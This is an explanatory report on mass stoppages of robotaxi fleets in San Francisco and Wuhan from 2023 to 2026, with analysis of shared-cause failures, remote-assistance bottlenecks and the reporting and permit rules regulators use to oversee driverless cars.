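Between August 2023 and July 2026, groups of robotaxis blocked streets at least four times, three times in San Francisco and once in Wuhan, China.

A driverless car that cannot continue stops and waits for help. Engineers call this safe stop a "minimal risk condition", but according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop to make a crash less likely, so another action might have been safer. Stopping is usually right for a single car, because other drivers can go round it until somebody moves it, but a hundred cars that stop at once can block buses, ambulances and the tow trucks coming to remove them.

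### North Beach, August 2023

State regulators approved the expansion of Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco on August 10, 2023, over the city's objections. Three days earlier, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) had listed almost 600 reports of unexpected stops by driverless cars and about 50 written reports that year of interference with the fire department. The companies did not disclose their own counts.

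Just after 11 p.m. on the day after the vote, up to ten Cruise cars stopped for 15 minutes on two narrow streets in the North Beach neighbourhood, according to Jalopnik's *Ten Cruise Robotaxis Block Traffic Just Days After Expanding Operations*. More Cruise cars stalled near Golden Gate Park, where the Outside Lands music festival was under way. Fortune (2023) reported that a police officer drove one of them away but could not take control of the others, and that the street eventually had to close.

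Cruise gave two explanations for the North Beach jam. It first blamed poor wireless connections, and the police confirmed that festival crowds had overloaded the mobile network, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). A few days later, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), Cruise said that a pedestrian had deliberately obstructed one car, which stopped to wait for instructions from a remote adviser, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. In this account, limited bandwidth still delayed the advisers' guidance to several cars.

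The two explanations are compatible. The pedestrian explains why the first car stopped, and the slow network helps explain why the cars took so long to get moving. None of these reports describes a delayed bus or ambulance, but city supervisor Aaron Peskin told the Chronicle that an emergency vehicle could not have got through.

### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these confirmation requests created a backlog.

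The times in the table come from Waymo's (2026) account to the CPUC and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also draws on fire and 911 records.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline |
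| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

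Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours of the outage. City staff were already having trouble by then, at the substation and on the phone. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Grant Avenue was also one of the two streets that Cruise's cars had blocked in 2023.

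City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes many more incidents went unrecorded because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

At a hearing on January 9, Waymo refused to disclose how many cars had stopped and called the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it published some figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, each time meeting the CPUC's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. The car later drove on by itself in over 96 percent of cases. Waymo added that the count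 includes some ordinary traffic delays.

SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

How badly the cars blocked the streets depended on how long the stops lasted and when they happened, as well as how many there were. If every stop lasted two minutes and they were spread evenly over the 11 hours, only about five cars would have been stopped at any moment. If the stops averaged ten minutes and all fell between 5 and 7 p.m., an average of 133 cars would have been stopped at once during those two hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

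Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its cars completed every ride that day. The cars used driver assistance and needed a person at the wheel, so their record shows little about how a driverless fleet would perform.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on busy roads in Wuhan. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", according to Singh's article *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, which is based on Reuters reporting.

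*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safe stop wherever they were. The police did not go into this detail, so the lost connection is a plausible cause but not an established one.

Many of the cars were on ring roads, where a stop is more dangerous than on a slow city street. Several drivers could not avoid hitting the stopped cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The emergency buttons and the phones in the back seats brought no effective help, so traffic police had to get people out. Neither account mentions delays to buses or ambulances.

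### The Fourth of July, 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a July 4 fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo's cars got stuck in the crowds and traffic, and some ran out of battery. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) cites NBC News's count of at least a dozen stationary cars in videos. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) puts the number at dozens. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area. Waymo gave no number in its public statements.

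Tow trucks could not get through the traffic either, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. In a letter asking the state for stricter rules, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the gridlock had trapped shuttle buses. He also cited reports that the manual controls for police and firefighters to move the cars "did not work as designed" (quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). None of these accounts describes a delayed ambulance.

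The robotaxis were only part of the problem. A plan to reserve lanes on Chestnut Street for buses fell through, and an emergency blocked an express bus lane for part of the evening, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. ALT 98.7 also reports unplanned road closures. The traffic trapped the robotaxis, which then held up more traffic. Nobody has measured how much of the delay they caused.

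### Independent stops and shared causes

If each of 1,000 robotaxis is stuck 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and they get stuck independently, then on average one is stuck at any given moment. The chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about one in nine million, and the chance of 100 or more is less than one in 10¹⁶⁰.

If one event a year also stops all 1,000 cars for an hour, a stoppage of more than 100 cars happens every year. Until the first one, each car's record is the same as it would be in a fleet without this weakness. Afterwards, a typical car has been stuck for 9.8 hours that year instead of 8.8, and someone checking the cars one by one could easily attribute the extra hour to chance.

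Adding cars to a fleet does not provide more evidence about how often the whole fleet will stop. A thousand cars in one city cover a thousand times the distance of a single car, but they are all exposed to the same power cuts. By the calculation RAND used for deaths, a company needs three years without a fleet-wide stoppage to be 95 percent confident that one happens less than once a year, whether it has ten cars or 10,000. A small pilot can also make the danger hard to see when a stoppage does happen, because ten stopped cars are only a nuisance.

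Robotaxi fleets are more prone to common-cause failures than human drivers, who respond to the same power cut or traffic jam in different ways. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Philip Koopman warns that 98 percent of cars getting something right "isn't so great" when there are 1,000 of them, since 20 would still have trouble. At the same success rate, a fleet that crossed 7,000 dark traffic signals without trouble would have failed at about 140 others.

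One stuck car can also stop others without any shared fault. At the March hearing, Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described robotaxis travelling in a long line. He said that if the first car cannot determine how to proceed, the rest stop behind it and block the road. According to Cruise's second account, roughly this happened in North Beach. Assessing each car's risk separately would miss this problem, because the number of cars affected depends on how many are following the first.

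### A queue for remote staff

In December, Waymo's cars in San Francisco all depended on the same remote staff. The company has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Such a group can cope with a small fleet and then fall behind as the fleet grows.

Suppose all 70 assistants are available, each request takes one minute to answer, and a car in the blackout then drives for an average of eight minutes before sending another (the times are invented). The assistants can answer 70 requests a minute, the number that 560 moving cars send. Another 70 cars are having requests answered at any moment, so the assistants can serve 630 cars, and any more have to queue.

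| Cars in the blackout | Assistants busy | Cars queueing | Average wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0 | None |
| 400 | 44 | 0 | None |
| 800 | 70 | 170 | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,600 | 70 | 970 | 13.9 minutes |

Requests would bunch together in practice, so some cars would wait even in a smaller fleet. But the calculation shows why a trial with 400 cars could go well and doubling the fleet might then stop hundreds of cars. Waymo says its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

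The company can raise the limit by hiring staff or by making the cars send requests less often. If the cars drove for 16 minutes between requests, the queue would not begin until 1,190 of them were in the blackout. A larger fleet or a bigger power cut could still put more cars than that in the blackout.

Passengers and emergency dispatchers needed help at the same time as the cars. Fortune (2025) describes a passenger who tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, gave up and walked home. A company staffed for a normal day will leave passengers, dispatchers and cars waiting during an emergency unless it can quickly move people from other work.

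### Networks, signals and power

Remote staff can help only if the cars can reach them. An overloaded mobile network slowed Cruise's advisers in 2023, and a broken link to the cloud may have stopped the cars in Wuhan. The December power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blamed the backlog of requests, but a larger emergency could increase requests and weaken the network at the same time.

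Backup systems are less useful if they share a power supply with the systems they back up. In December, power failed at traffic lights and at Waymo's facilities on the same afternoon. A company that treated these failures as independent would badly underestimate the chance of both happening together. If each happened on one day in a thousand, independent failures would coincide about once every 2,700 years, while failures that always had the same cause would coincide about once every three years.

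Robotaxis normally charge in turn because they run low at different times. A long traffic jam can keep all of them from reaching a charger. If half the cars in the jam have less than two hours of charge left for their computers and heating, a three-hour jam will leave at least that half with flat batteries. Better software for crossing junctions cannot move a car with a flat battery, and a tow truck has to get through the same jam to reach it.

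### What later events show about the fixes

Cruise said it had addressed the problems in North Beach and that they did not recur during the other two days of the festival. It told Peskin it was considering its own mobile network for San Francisco. Two days without a recurrence are weak evidence that its changes worked, and the company ended its robotaxi operations by the end of 2024, so the changes were never tested for long.

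Waymo had a warning about its hotline six months before the power cut. On June 8, 2025, during another emergency operation, dispatchers called five times and spent a total of 38 minutes on the calls without getting effective help, and the mayor had to text the company. The delays were worse during the power cut in December. At the March hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper admitted that the company had performed badly and promised to keep a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

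The company also changed its software so that it can mark an area as blacked out. Cars there can then take the outage into account when signals are dark and request confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an alert to staff. These changes address the cause of the backlog, but the Fourth of July did not test them because dark signals were not the problem that night.

On the Fourth of July, Waymo did poorly both at keeping its cars from blocking traffic and at clearing them quickly. A geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage where the cars went, did not prevent the jam. Waymo said its roadside teams worked quickly with the authorities. That is hard to reconcile with removals that took hours, though the traffic would have slowed any crew.

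Waymo points out that it has successfully served other large events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. This suggests it can handle some crowds, but not necessarily one that has already stopped traffic. The company has also had problems with emergency services outside San Francisco. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which officials in Austin said that Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026.

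Fewer requests for confirmation may also mean more mistakes. Waymo introduced the requests as a precaution, and a car that "more decisively" crosses junctions where the traffic signals are out will occasionally cross when it should have waited. To show that the change is an improvement, the company would need to publish the number of collisions and near misses at these junctions as well as the number of stops.

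There is little evidence yet about Baidu's fixes. A hundred days after the stoppage, 凤凰网科技 reported that most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers. Less than a week later, the Korean article *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) reported that Baidu was resuming service in steps. The two reports may describe different stages, and neither gives results from a test in which the cars lost their connection.

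### Drills and loss-of-connection tests

Koopman proposes a full-scale disaster drill in San Francisco. American airports must hold such a drill every three years, with real ambulances and volunteers who play the injured. Koopman argues that only a drill will expose assumptions nobody thought to check, such as that a phone number is correct or a list of hospitals is complete. In Carrier Management (2025), he says that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that a robotaxi company can handle an earthquake.

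A drill for robotaxis would test the company's staff as much as its cars. Dispatchers could call the hotline while help requests come in from hundreds of simulated cars, and fire crews could try to move real cars by hand. Organisers would record how long each call and removal took. The drill would be expensive. People who know a drill is coming may perform unusually well, so the company should not know the exact time or scenario in advance.

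The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) proposes a cheaper first stage. Companies would write emergency plans and test them with city agencies in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through a hypothetical disaster. They would also test the plans on the road if a city asked. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet, and companies would update their plans whenever they added cars or areas. The city also wants the time, place and length of each stoppage so that it can compare the exercises with real events.

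A loss-of-connection test could start with ten empty cars on a quiet night. The operator would cut their mobile links without warning, then count how many reached a safe parking place and how many stopped in a traffic lane. It could repeat the test with 50 cars and then 200, first in simulation and then on closed roads. The larger tests matter even though the software is identical, because an area with enough kerb space for ten cars may not have enough for 200.

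A robotaxi needs some way to keep driving without remote help, at least until it is out of the way. Cruise said its cars could already drive without remote support and would try to pull off the road if the network failed. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the car's own system to choose a reasonable course of action when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement would address the cause reported in Wuhan, but a car surrounded by stationary traffic would still be unable to move out of the way.

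Limiting the number of robotaxis in an area would reduce the damage from a mass stoppage, whatever its cause. Suppose a district has 20 recovery crews that can each clear one car in half an hour (the numbers are again invented). Together they can clear 40 cars an hour, so a city that wants its streets open again within an hour should allow no more than 40 robotaxis there at once. If traffic makes each removal take three hours, as some did in July, the same crews can clear fewer than seven cars an hour.

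A limit on the whole fleet would be less effective, because the cars gather where passengers want them. In 2023, festival-goers drew many of Cruise's cars into the same crowded streets. One ride-hailing driver told Axios that robotaxis should make up no more than 5 percent of California's ride-hailing vehicles, but even a small share of those vehicles could block the streets around a stadium.

Lower limits around big events would also leave some people without a ride. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from such events might work for a while but not permanently, because janitors still need to get home at night and hospital technicians to work. A company could earn a higher limit by showing in drills how many cars it can clear in an hour while surrounding traffic is stopped.

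## Staged permits and monitoring rules, 2021–2026

Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, could suspend or revoke a company's permit but could not order it to run fewer cars or keep them off certain roads. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes how the state replaced this system.

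### California's permits

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which allows a company to charge passengers. Thirty-six companies hold permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits to deploy cars without a driver.

A company that carries paying passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how the two agencies divide the work. The DMV decides whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk of crashes or injuries in the operating conditions the company has applied for (roads, speeds, weather and hours). The CPUC then checks the company's passenger safety plan, including how riders find the right car and get help during a trip. Waymo's service has grown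 in four approved steps.

| New area or vehicle | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |

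The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys, protested the last step. It feared that stopped Waymo cars would block streets and trolley tracks, and pointed to San Francisco's power cut. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether the service came to them. CPUC staff ruled that neither concern was a valid ground for protest, because they were reviewing only the passenger safety plan. They considered road safety the DMV's responsibility and left local control to a separate rulemaking.

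But the DMV's test covers crashes and injuries. A fleet that delayed every bus in San Diego by five minutes without hitting any could pass both reviews. The CPUC did ask Waymo in May 2026 how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams two weeks later.

### The dispute of 2023

In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority urged the California Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request for commercial service throughout the city. Its letter described unplanned stops by autonomous vehicles that lasted from minutes to hours, many of them downtown or on streets with public transport. The city wanted companies to expand in stages, using data from each stage to qualify for the next.

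In August the CPUC voted three to one to approve both Waymo and Cruise, with no limit on fleet size. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, conceded that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he expected them to make roads safer.

Under the city's proposal, the jam in North Beach the next night would have counted against the next expansion. Smaller steps would not have prevented the jam, because Cruise's cars were already on the streets. The DMV had no penalty short of suspension, so it negotiated, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

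Halving a fleet limits how many cars can block a street at once, but it does not correct a fault shared by the remaining cars. Regulators also cannot monitor a fleet properly if the company chooses which part of a recording they see. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, amid claims that the company had shown officials a video that paused before the dragging.

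Pony.AI was the only other company to lose a California permit, after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. A rounding error had made the software shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. The federal safety regulator later accepted a software fix for the three affected cars, but the DMV had already withdrawn the whole permit.

### Targeted restrictions

Under the rules of April 28, 2026, the DMV can reduce the number of cars in an area or limit the hours they run. It can also bar them from certain roads or from driving in certain weather, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data on how it has corrected the problem.

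The rules also require 50,000 miles of testing with a test driver before the maker of a passenger car can get a permit for driverless testing or deployment. This may keep out companies that have hardly tested at all, but it provides little evidence about rare crashes.

Heavy autonomous trucks must complete 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, plans to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). If each drove 300 miles a day, the fleet would cover 9 million miles a day. A fault that occurs on average once in a million miles has a 37 percent chance of never appearing during the required tests, but it would occur about nine times a day in that fleet.

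Companies must now report each "immobilization" instead of each disengagement. They must include how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at the same time. Before this, the DMV learned of such events only from social media and the news.

The definition leaves out most of the stops that troubled San Francisco. An immobilization counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Under this definition, Waymo would have had to report at most about 64 of its 1,593 stops during the December 2025 power cut, because in the other cases the car later drove on by itself. A car that blocked a bus for ten minutes while it waited for remote advice would not appear in the data.

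The rules on hard braking have a similar gap. They apply only to cars on testing permits, so Waymo's commercial fleet is exempt. They also cover only braking that is harder than 5 metres per second squared and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. In the cruise-control experiments, the drop in speed that grew from car to car started at 6 miles per hour (2.7 metres per second), which would have been too small to report.

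Other parts of the rules respond to complaints from emergency services. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Officials can also tell a company to move its cars out of an area within two minutes. During the power cut, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes.

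### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service was a staged expansion onto a new type of road. Before the launch, the company tested on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

The table draws on *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed for the June recall with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Later dates come from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the November recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

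| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix |
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction; Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
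| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| June 16–29 | The cars receive new software; freeway driving resumes from June 25 |
| July 29 | Public freeway rides return, first in Phoenix |
| September | Freeway rides begin in Austin |
| October 1–November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo changes where its cars may drive, to keep them away from closures |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter coned-off lanes |
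| November 11 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars |

The DMV also acted because a Waymo car had tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too. The company said the 11 incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries.

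Reports disagree about the date of one incident behind the order, in which three cars entered a closure near Burlingame. A DMV spokesman gave November 5, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) implies the following week. Either way, the recall lists three entries into closures on November 9, after Waymo had tried to keep its cars away from them.

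### Why the June fix was not enough

Waymo found that the May incidents happened because its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard. The June update made cars better at recognising these zones, gave the zones more priority, and slowed the cars down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its planning around scheduled closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

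The recall filing describes these changes but does not give the number of closures Waymo had tested them on. The company may have had good results that it did not publish. Its safety committee had imposed the restrictions in May, and Waymo already expected to resume "soon" when the pause became public, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The July return covered the company's whole service area, including places with construction, according to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo.

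Two months without an incident after the return would have been weak evidence that the update worked. In the service's first six months, the incidents in the recall filing fell on three dates, or about one every two months. If the update had not changed that rate, Waymo would have had a 37 percent chance of seeing no incidents in August and September. It would have needed about six months without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen.

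Counting miles would not have helped much either, because most freeway miles have no construction. The incidents also clustered, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. If one car mishandles a closure, others that reach it may well do the same. Repeated passes through the same closure therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of passes through different closures.

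A company's cars would have to handle about 300 different closures without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that they mishandle fewer than one in a hundred. For fewer than one in a thousand, they would have to handle about 3,000. Ten cars with drivers ready to take over could together encounter 50 different closures a night, enough to meet the first standard in six nights or the second in 60. These nightly figures are invented, but such a test is far more practical than proving a low death rate.

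It would need to include different ways of closing a lane. Some of the closures that Waymo's cars mishandled in the autumn involved patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong, whereas the May incidents involved cones, so an update that handled the May closures might still fail at others.

Remote help is also less useful on a freeway. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of the Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays matter more at 70 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels more than 300 metres while it waits ten seconds for advice, whereas on a city street it could stop and wait.

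A stopping rule could have limited the damage. If Waymo and the DMV had agreed in July to suspend the service for review after one entry into a closed lane, the first incident in October would have triggered a suspension, and the other ten would not have happened. But the DMV might not have learned of the first incident in time, because crash and immobilization reports would not cover a car that drives through a closed lane without crashing or getting stuck.

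In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. As with the freeway recall, the fix may have failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began asking whether the update had worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it.

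Rivers reports that at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed freeway lanes. Hawkins suggested that an update for this problem had already gone out, but the one Waymo completed on November 6 concerned police officers directing traffic at junctions. The freeways remained shut to Waymo's driverless cars. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

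The order was still much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo's cars continued to run on city streets, where the company has its strongest safety record.

### Monitoring duties in other places

Since 2021, a NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that occur while an automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds after it was on. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Companies report minor crashes monthly. NHTSA can open an investigation and, if it finds a safety defect, force a recall. California now requires companies to send the same data to the DMV, and will keep requiring it if the federal order ends.

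The federal order covers some harm to other traffic. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of a Waymo car in San Francisco that slowed to a stop in its lane, waiting to move left, and allegedly contributed to a collision between two SUVs. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes such crashes.

According to Land Line, California's public dashboard listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 as of November 19, and 536 of them involved Waymo cars. Such totals are easy to misread, because Waymo's share mostly reflects how much of the state's driverless driving it does.

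EU rules from 2022 require makers of fully automated vehicles to report crashes, failures to reach a safe stop, driving outside the approved conditions, and safety-related communication problems. The makers report to the authorities that approve vehicles, which can restrict or withdraw an approval. These rules initially applied only to small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of each type a year. The limit applied to production across the EU, so a company could still have put all 1,500 cars in one city. The UN regulations of June 2026 also require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences.

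Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require safety information from both the company responsible for the driving system and the operator, and to vary, suspend or withdraw their permissions. The government must also monitor how automated vehicles perform in general and publish the results each year. An operator needs the local taxi licensing authority's consent to run a taxi-like service under the Act's permit scheme, a power similar to the one San Diego's transit agency wanted. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of it yet.

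China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in 2023 under which driverless taxis send key operating data in real time to the operator and the local transport department. The guidelines also call for at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants could cover only about 210 cars, although they advise the cars rather than drive them. A live feed would be valuable during a mass stoppage, but it could fail along with the cars' own connection, as may have happened in Wuhan.

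China also froze new permits for driverless cars and later lifted the freeze. A freeze keeps fleets from growing but does not address faults in the cars already on the road. The draft safety standard of June 2026 addresses one such fault by requiring cars to cope when their connection or remote assistance fails.

| Rules | What companies report | To whom | What the authority can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
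| US federal order | Crashes | NHTSA | Use of defective cars, through a recall |
| California, 2026 | Crashes, immobilized cars, some system failures, total miles | DMV | All driving, or driving in certain places, hours or conditions |
| EU and UN | Crashes and other serious occurrences | The approving authority | A type of vehicle |
| Britain, 2024 Act | Safety information the government requires | The government | A driving system or an operator |
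| China | Key operating data in real time | The local transport department | New permits and local services |

None of these rules requires a company to report how much it delays other traffic.

### Measuring effects on the network

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products published in 2020, requires companies to keep checking their safety case after release, using safety performance indicators that each test one of its claims against a threshold. For example, a company might claim that its cars hardly ever pass within one metre of a pedestrian. If the recorded rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct the car or the safety case.

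The same method could apply to the road network. A company could claim in its safety case that it will move any stuck car within 15 minutes and that its fleet will never delay an ambulance by more than two minutes. In December 2025, a Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Nobody crashed, but that delay would have disproved part of such a safety case.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | What is missing |
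|---|---|---|
| Minutes of blocked lane | The robotaxi company | Stops that end when the car drives on by itself |
| Bus and tram delay | The transit agency | The times and places of robotaxi stops, to find the cause |
| Emergency-response delay | Fire departments and dispatchers | Incidents that busy crews don't write down |
| Miles driven empty | The company, which reports them to the CPUC | How passengers would otherwise have travelled |
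| Near misses and other UL 4600 indicators | The company | Independent access to the records |

Minutes of blocked lane are a better measure than the number of stops. A fleet with 100 two-minute stops blocks a lane for 200 minutes, while one with ten one-hour stops blocks it for 600. By number of stops, the second fleet would look ten times better.

A city needs to know the total time that vehicles block its streets as well as the rate per mile, because the total can rise as a fleet grows even if the rate falls. Similarly, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles rose in 2025 while its crash rate fell.

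To find out why a bus was late, an analyst has to match the transit agency's records with the company's. Public data often make this impossible. The federal report on the two SUVs gives the time to the minute, but the day of the month and the road names are blacked out. San Francisco could not tell from the public copy whether any of its buses had been nearby.

Companies have reasons to withhold exact trip records, which could reveal where passengers live and where a competitor might find customers. But a stopped car's position is visible to everyone on the street, and a city can use it without knowing who was inside. A regulator could publish the time, place and length of every stop of two minutes or more and keep trip records confidential.

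### "Prove it before you deploy it"

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has summed up his demand as "Prove it before you deploy it". The strongest argument for this demand is that the worst failures so far were easy to foresee. Power cuts, fireworks crowds and roadworks happen every year, and a company can stage a version of each without putting the public at risk. Testing with traffic cones on a closed road would have cost much less than two recalls.

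The people harmed or inconvenienced by a deployment also have no say in it. They include bus passengers, patients waiting for ambulances and workers in closed lanes. Firefighters and dispatchers lose time to a private company's problems during emergencies, and the company doesn't pay for that time. A city has the most influence before a fleet arrives, because a service gets harder to withdraw as it grows and passengers and jobs come to depend on it.

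The demand is reasonable for failures that a drill or a closed-road test can reproduce, but much less practical for slow or rare effects. Nobody can prove in advance how many people will stop taking the bus, and no company can demonstrate a low death rate without driving hundreds of millions of miles. If the rule covered these effects too, no service could ever start, and if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, waiting also leads to deaths.

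### The case for learning in service

Operators argue that testers can never anticipate every situation on the road. Waymo tested extensively before opening its freeway service but still missed the closures in Phoenix. It updated its whole freeway fleet in two weeks, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a company spokesperson who called the November recalls "standard steps" as Waymo expands to harder driving.

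The service also has immediate benefits. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, and they carry people who cannot drive. The California Public Utilities Commission received 29 letters supporting Waymo's latest expansion, from groups that included the National Federation of the Blind of California, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and cycling organisations.

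Waymo also restricted freeway driving the day after each of the incidents on April 19 and May 18, before any regulator ordered it to. But learning in service justifies the risk only if problems stay fixed, and the cars entered closed lanes again after the June update. Waymo lost money while its freeway service was shut, and in April, May and July it also decided when the evidence was good enough to reopen the service.

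### Dynamic certification

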